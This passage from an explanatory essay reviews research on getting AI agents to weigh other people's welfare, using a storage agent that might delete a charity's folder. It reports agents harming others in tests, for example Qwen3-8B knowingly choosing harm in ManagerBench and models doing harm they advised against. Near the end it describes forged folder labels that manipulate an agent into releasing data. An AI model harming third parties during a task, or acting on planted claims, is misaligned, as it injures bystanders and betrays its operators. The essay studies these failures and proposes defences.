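They tested this on a simulated robot sharing a small grid with a cat. Either could injure the other in a collision, and the robot earned a point for every step it kept working. An injured cat left the grid, so a selfish robot gained from injuring it. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but they injured the cat less and eventually learned to survive without harming it. In another grid, where each extra battery was worth less than the last, a β of 0.5 led to the most equal division between the robot and a simulated human.

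The method suits the cat example because a collision is bad for both the robot and the cat. It could fail badly on the shared drive. If the agent is rewarded only for freeing space and imagines itself in the volunteers' place, it will conclude that losing 300 gigabytes is good for them. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket while a cat would not. Their program also gave the robot the cat's location even when the robot could not see it, whereas a storage agent has to discover that the volunteers exist.

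*EMOTE* (2023) replaces the fixed swap with a learned one. Its agent learns, partly from how another agent behaves, to translate that agent's situation into a comparable one of its own. In one game it learned to treat the other agent's food pellets as equivalent to its own, and its own pellets as no more important to the other than bare floor. But when the other agent headed for a door with a button in front of it, the learner sometimes treated the button as food. A storage agent using this approach might learn from the morning visits in the log that somebody values the folder, but it might equally mistake an automatic backup program for a person who values it.

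### A weight on other people's welfare

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do not assume that others want what the agent wants. They give the agent a list of possible value functions, each describing how good a situation would be for somebody else, with a probability for each. When the agent finishes its task, its total reward is, leaving out the discount for future rewards,

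R = α₁ × (reward for the task) + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

where s is the situation the agent leaves behind, V(s) is how good that situation is for somebody with value function V, and P(V) is the probability of V. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the task and on other people.

In an invented example, the storage agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching two terabytes by deleting the charity's folder, and 7 for the slower job of finding duplicates. It estimates a 30% chance that somebody depends on the folder and would lose 40, which makes the expected loss 12. With α₁ at 1, deleting the folder is worth 10 − 12α₂ and sparing it is worth 7, so the agent spares the folder if α₂ is above 0.25.

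Opening the access log might raise that probability to 95%. Deleting would then be worth 10 − 38α₂, and an α₂ of 0.08 would be enough to stop the agent from deleting the folder. But if the agent never opens the log and puts the probability at 1%, even an α₂ of 1 won't make up for not finding out who would be affected. Deleting would still be worth 9.6, which is more than 7, so the agent would delete the folder.

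The researchers also describe a cautious version, in which the agent counts only the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. The agent would then keep the charity's folder even if the chance of harm were only 1%, but it would also keep the old wallpapers if anyone might want them.

Their own tests used a simulated workshop with one key, which two agents both needed. An agent with an α₂ of 0 left with the key, so the other could not finish. Once α₂ exceeded about 0.011, the agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other's by 90. A little concern can therefore prevent a large harm when avoiding it takes little sacrifice. When α₂ was above 1, the agent let the other go first, which improved the other's result but left their combined score unchanged.

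The game supplied the numbers for other people's welfare, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would get them in practice, though they suggest observation, simulation or asking many people. A language model has some advantage here because it has already learned that people who cannot leave home need their meals. But the models that Zhou and colleagues tested often did harm that they advised against when asked, so it may be harder to make an agent give weight to other people's welfare than to have it estimate that welfare.

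The method can also favour one victim at another's expense. In one example, an agent cares ten times as much about the owner of a garden as about anyone else. It gives up 50 points to fence the garden, which forces a third agent to walk the long way round. A charity with a high coefficient could be protected in the same way while other clients lost their files. The general version of the formula can reduce this risk because its list of value functions can include people the agent cannot name, but it gives no weight to anyone missing from the list.

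Another problem with adding up everyone's welfare is that enough small gains can outweigh a serious loss. If deleting the folder made backups slightly faster for two hundred clients, worth 0.3 to each, the total gain of 60 would exceed the charity's loss of 40. Another version of the formula gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start, so those gains would not count. This is closer to how most people think about harm, but it could stop the agent from accepting a trivial loss to one client for a large benefit to the rest.

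### Representing others as oneself

Another proposal is to change how the model represents people, without adding a score or a new term to its reward. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), from researchers at the technology company AE Studio, describes training that makes a model's representations of itself and of others more alike. Trainers use pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they concern the model or somebody else, and adjust the model until its internal activity on the two is more similar.

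Research on people gives the idea some support. The paper cites work in which brain responses to one's own and others' distress overlapped more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathy. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that increasing the overlap would make people kinder, let alone language models.

The paper's title mentions honesty as well as safety. The connection is plausible, because a liar has to keep track of the difference between what he believes and what he wants someone else to believe. But an agent can delete the charity's folder without lying to anyone, so even a large fall in deception would be weak evidence that the agent had become more careful with third parties.

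More overlap could also remove a distinction that the agent needs. The agent knows that the folder is about to be deleted and the volunteers don't, and it has to represent that difference to see why it should warn them. *The Pain Axis* found a pain direction that responded much more to attacks on the model than to a user's suffering. Researchers could test whether overlap training narrows that gap, then count deletions on the shared drive. If the training only made the model more distressed, it would be worth stopping before the second step.

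### Naming people in tool outputs

Designers could try something much simpler than any of this and change what the agent reads. When it lists the drive, the tool could add a note to the charity's line:

`/shared/clients/hmk/rounds   300 GB   read daily by meal-delivery volunteers; ask client support before deleting`

This would help an agent that never opens the log more than it would help one that recognises a harm and chooses it anyway, as Qwen3-8B did in *ManagerBench*.

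Zhou et al. came fairly close to testing such a note when they put a plain warning in a colleague's email. The warning reduced harmful bookings, especially when the model reasoned first. But it stated both the danger and whom it threatened, so the result does not show what effect naming the person had. In Raiyan's donation experiments, a story mattered more than a name, which suggests that the note should describe what people use the folder for. Including the coordinator's name would probably add little and could compromise her privacy.

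An agent that responds to victims also gives people a reason to invent them. A client who wanted free storage could label a folder of wallpapers "children's medical records", and an attacker could describe an imaginary emergency to make the agent hand over data. The tool should build the note from access logs and verified accounts, not from text that the folder's users can edit. Designers could also limit the note to making the agent pause and ask the owner, so that a false claim only leads to an unnecessary message. People would have more reason to forge a note if it could unlock extra storage or private files.

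Clients without a note, such as a clinic whose staff never described their files, may suffer instead. Naming the person who will bear a loss can also make that person a convenient target, as it seemed to do in Chen's elimination game. The tool could reduce both risks by reporting recent use in the same form for every folder, marking missing descriptions as "purpose unknown", and giving the same instruction to ask before deleting. This would give the clinic the same protection as the charity, although the manager might have to wait until tomorrow for the two terabytes.
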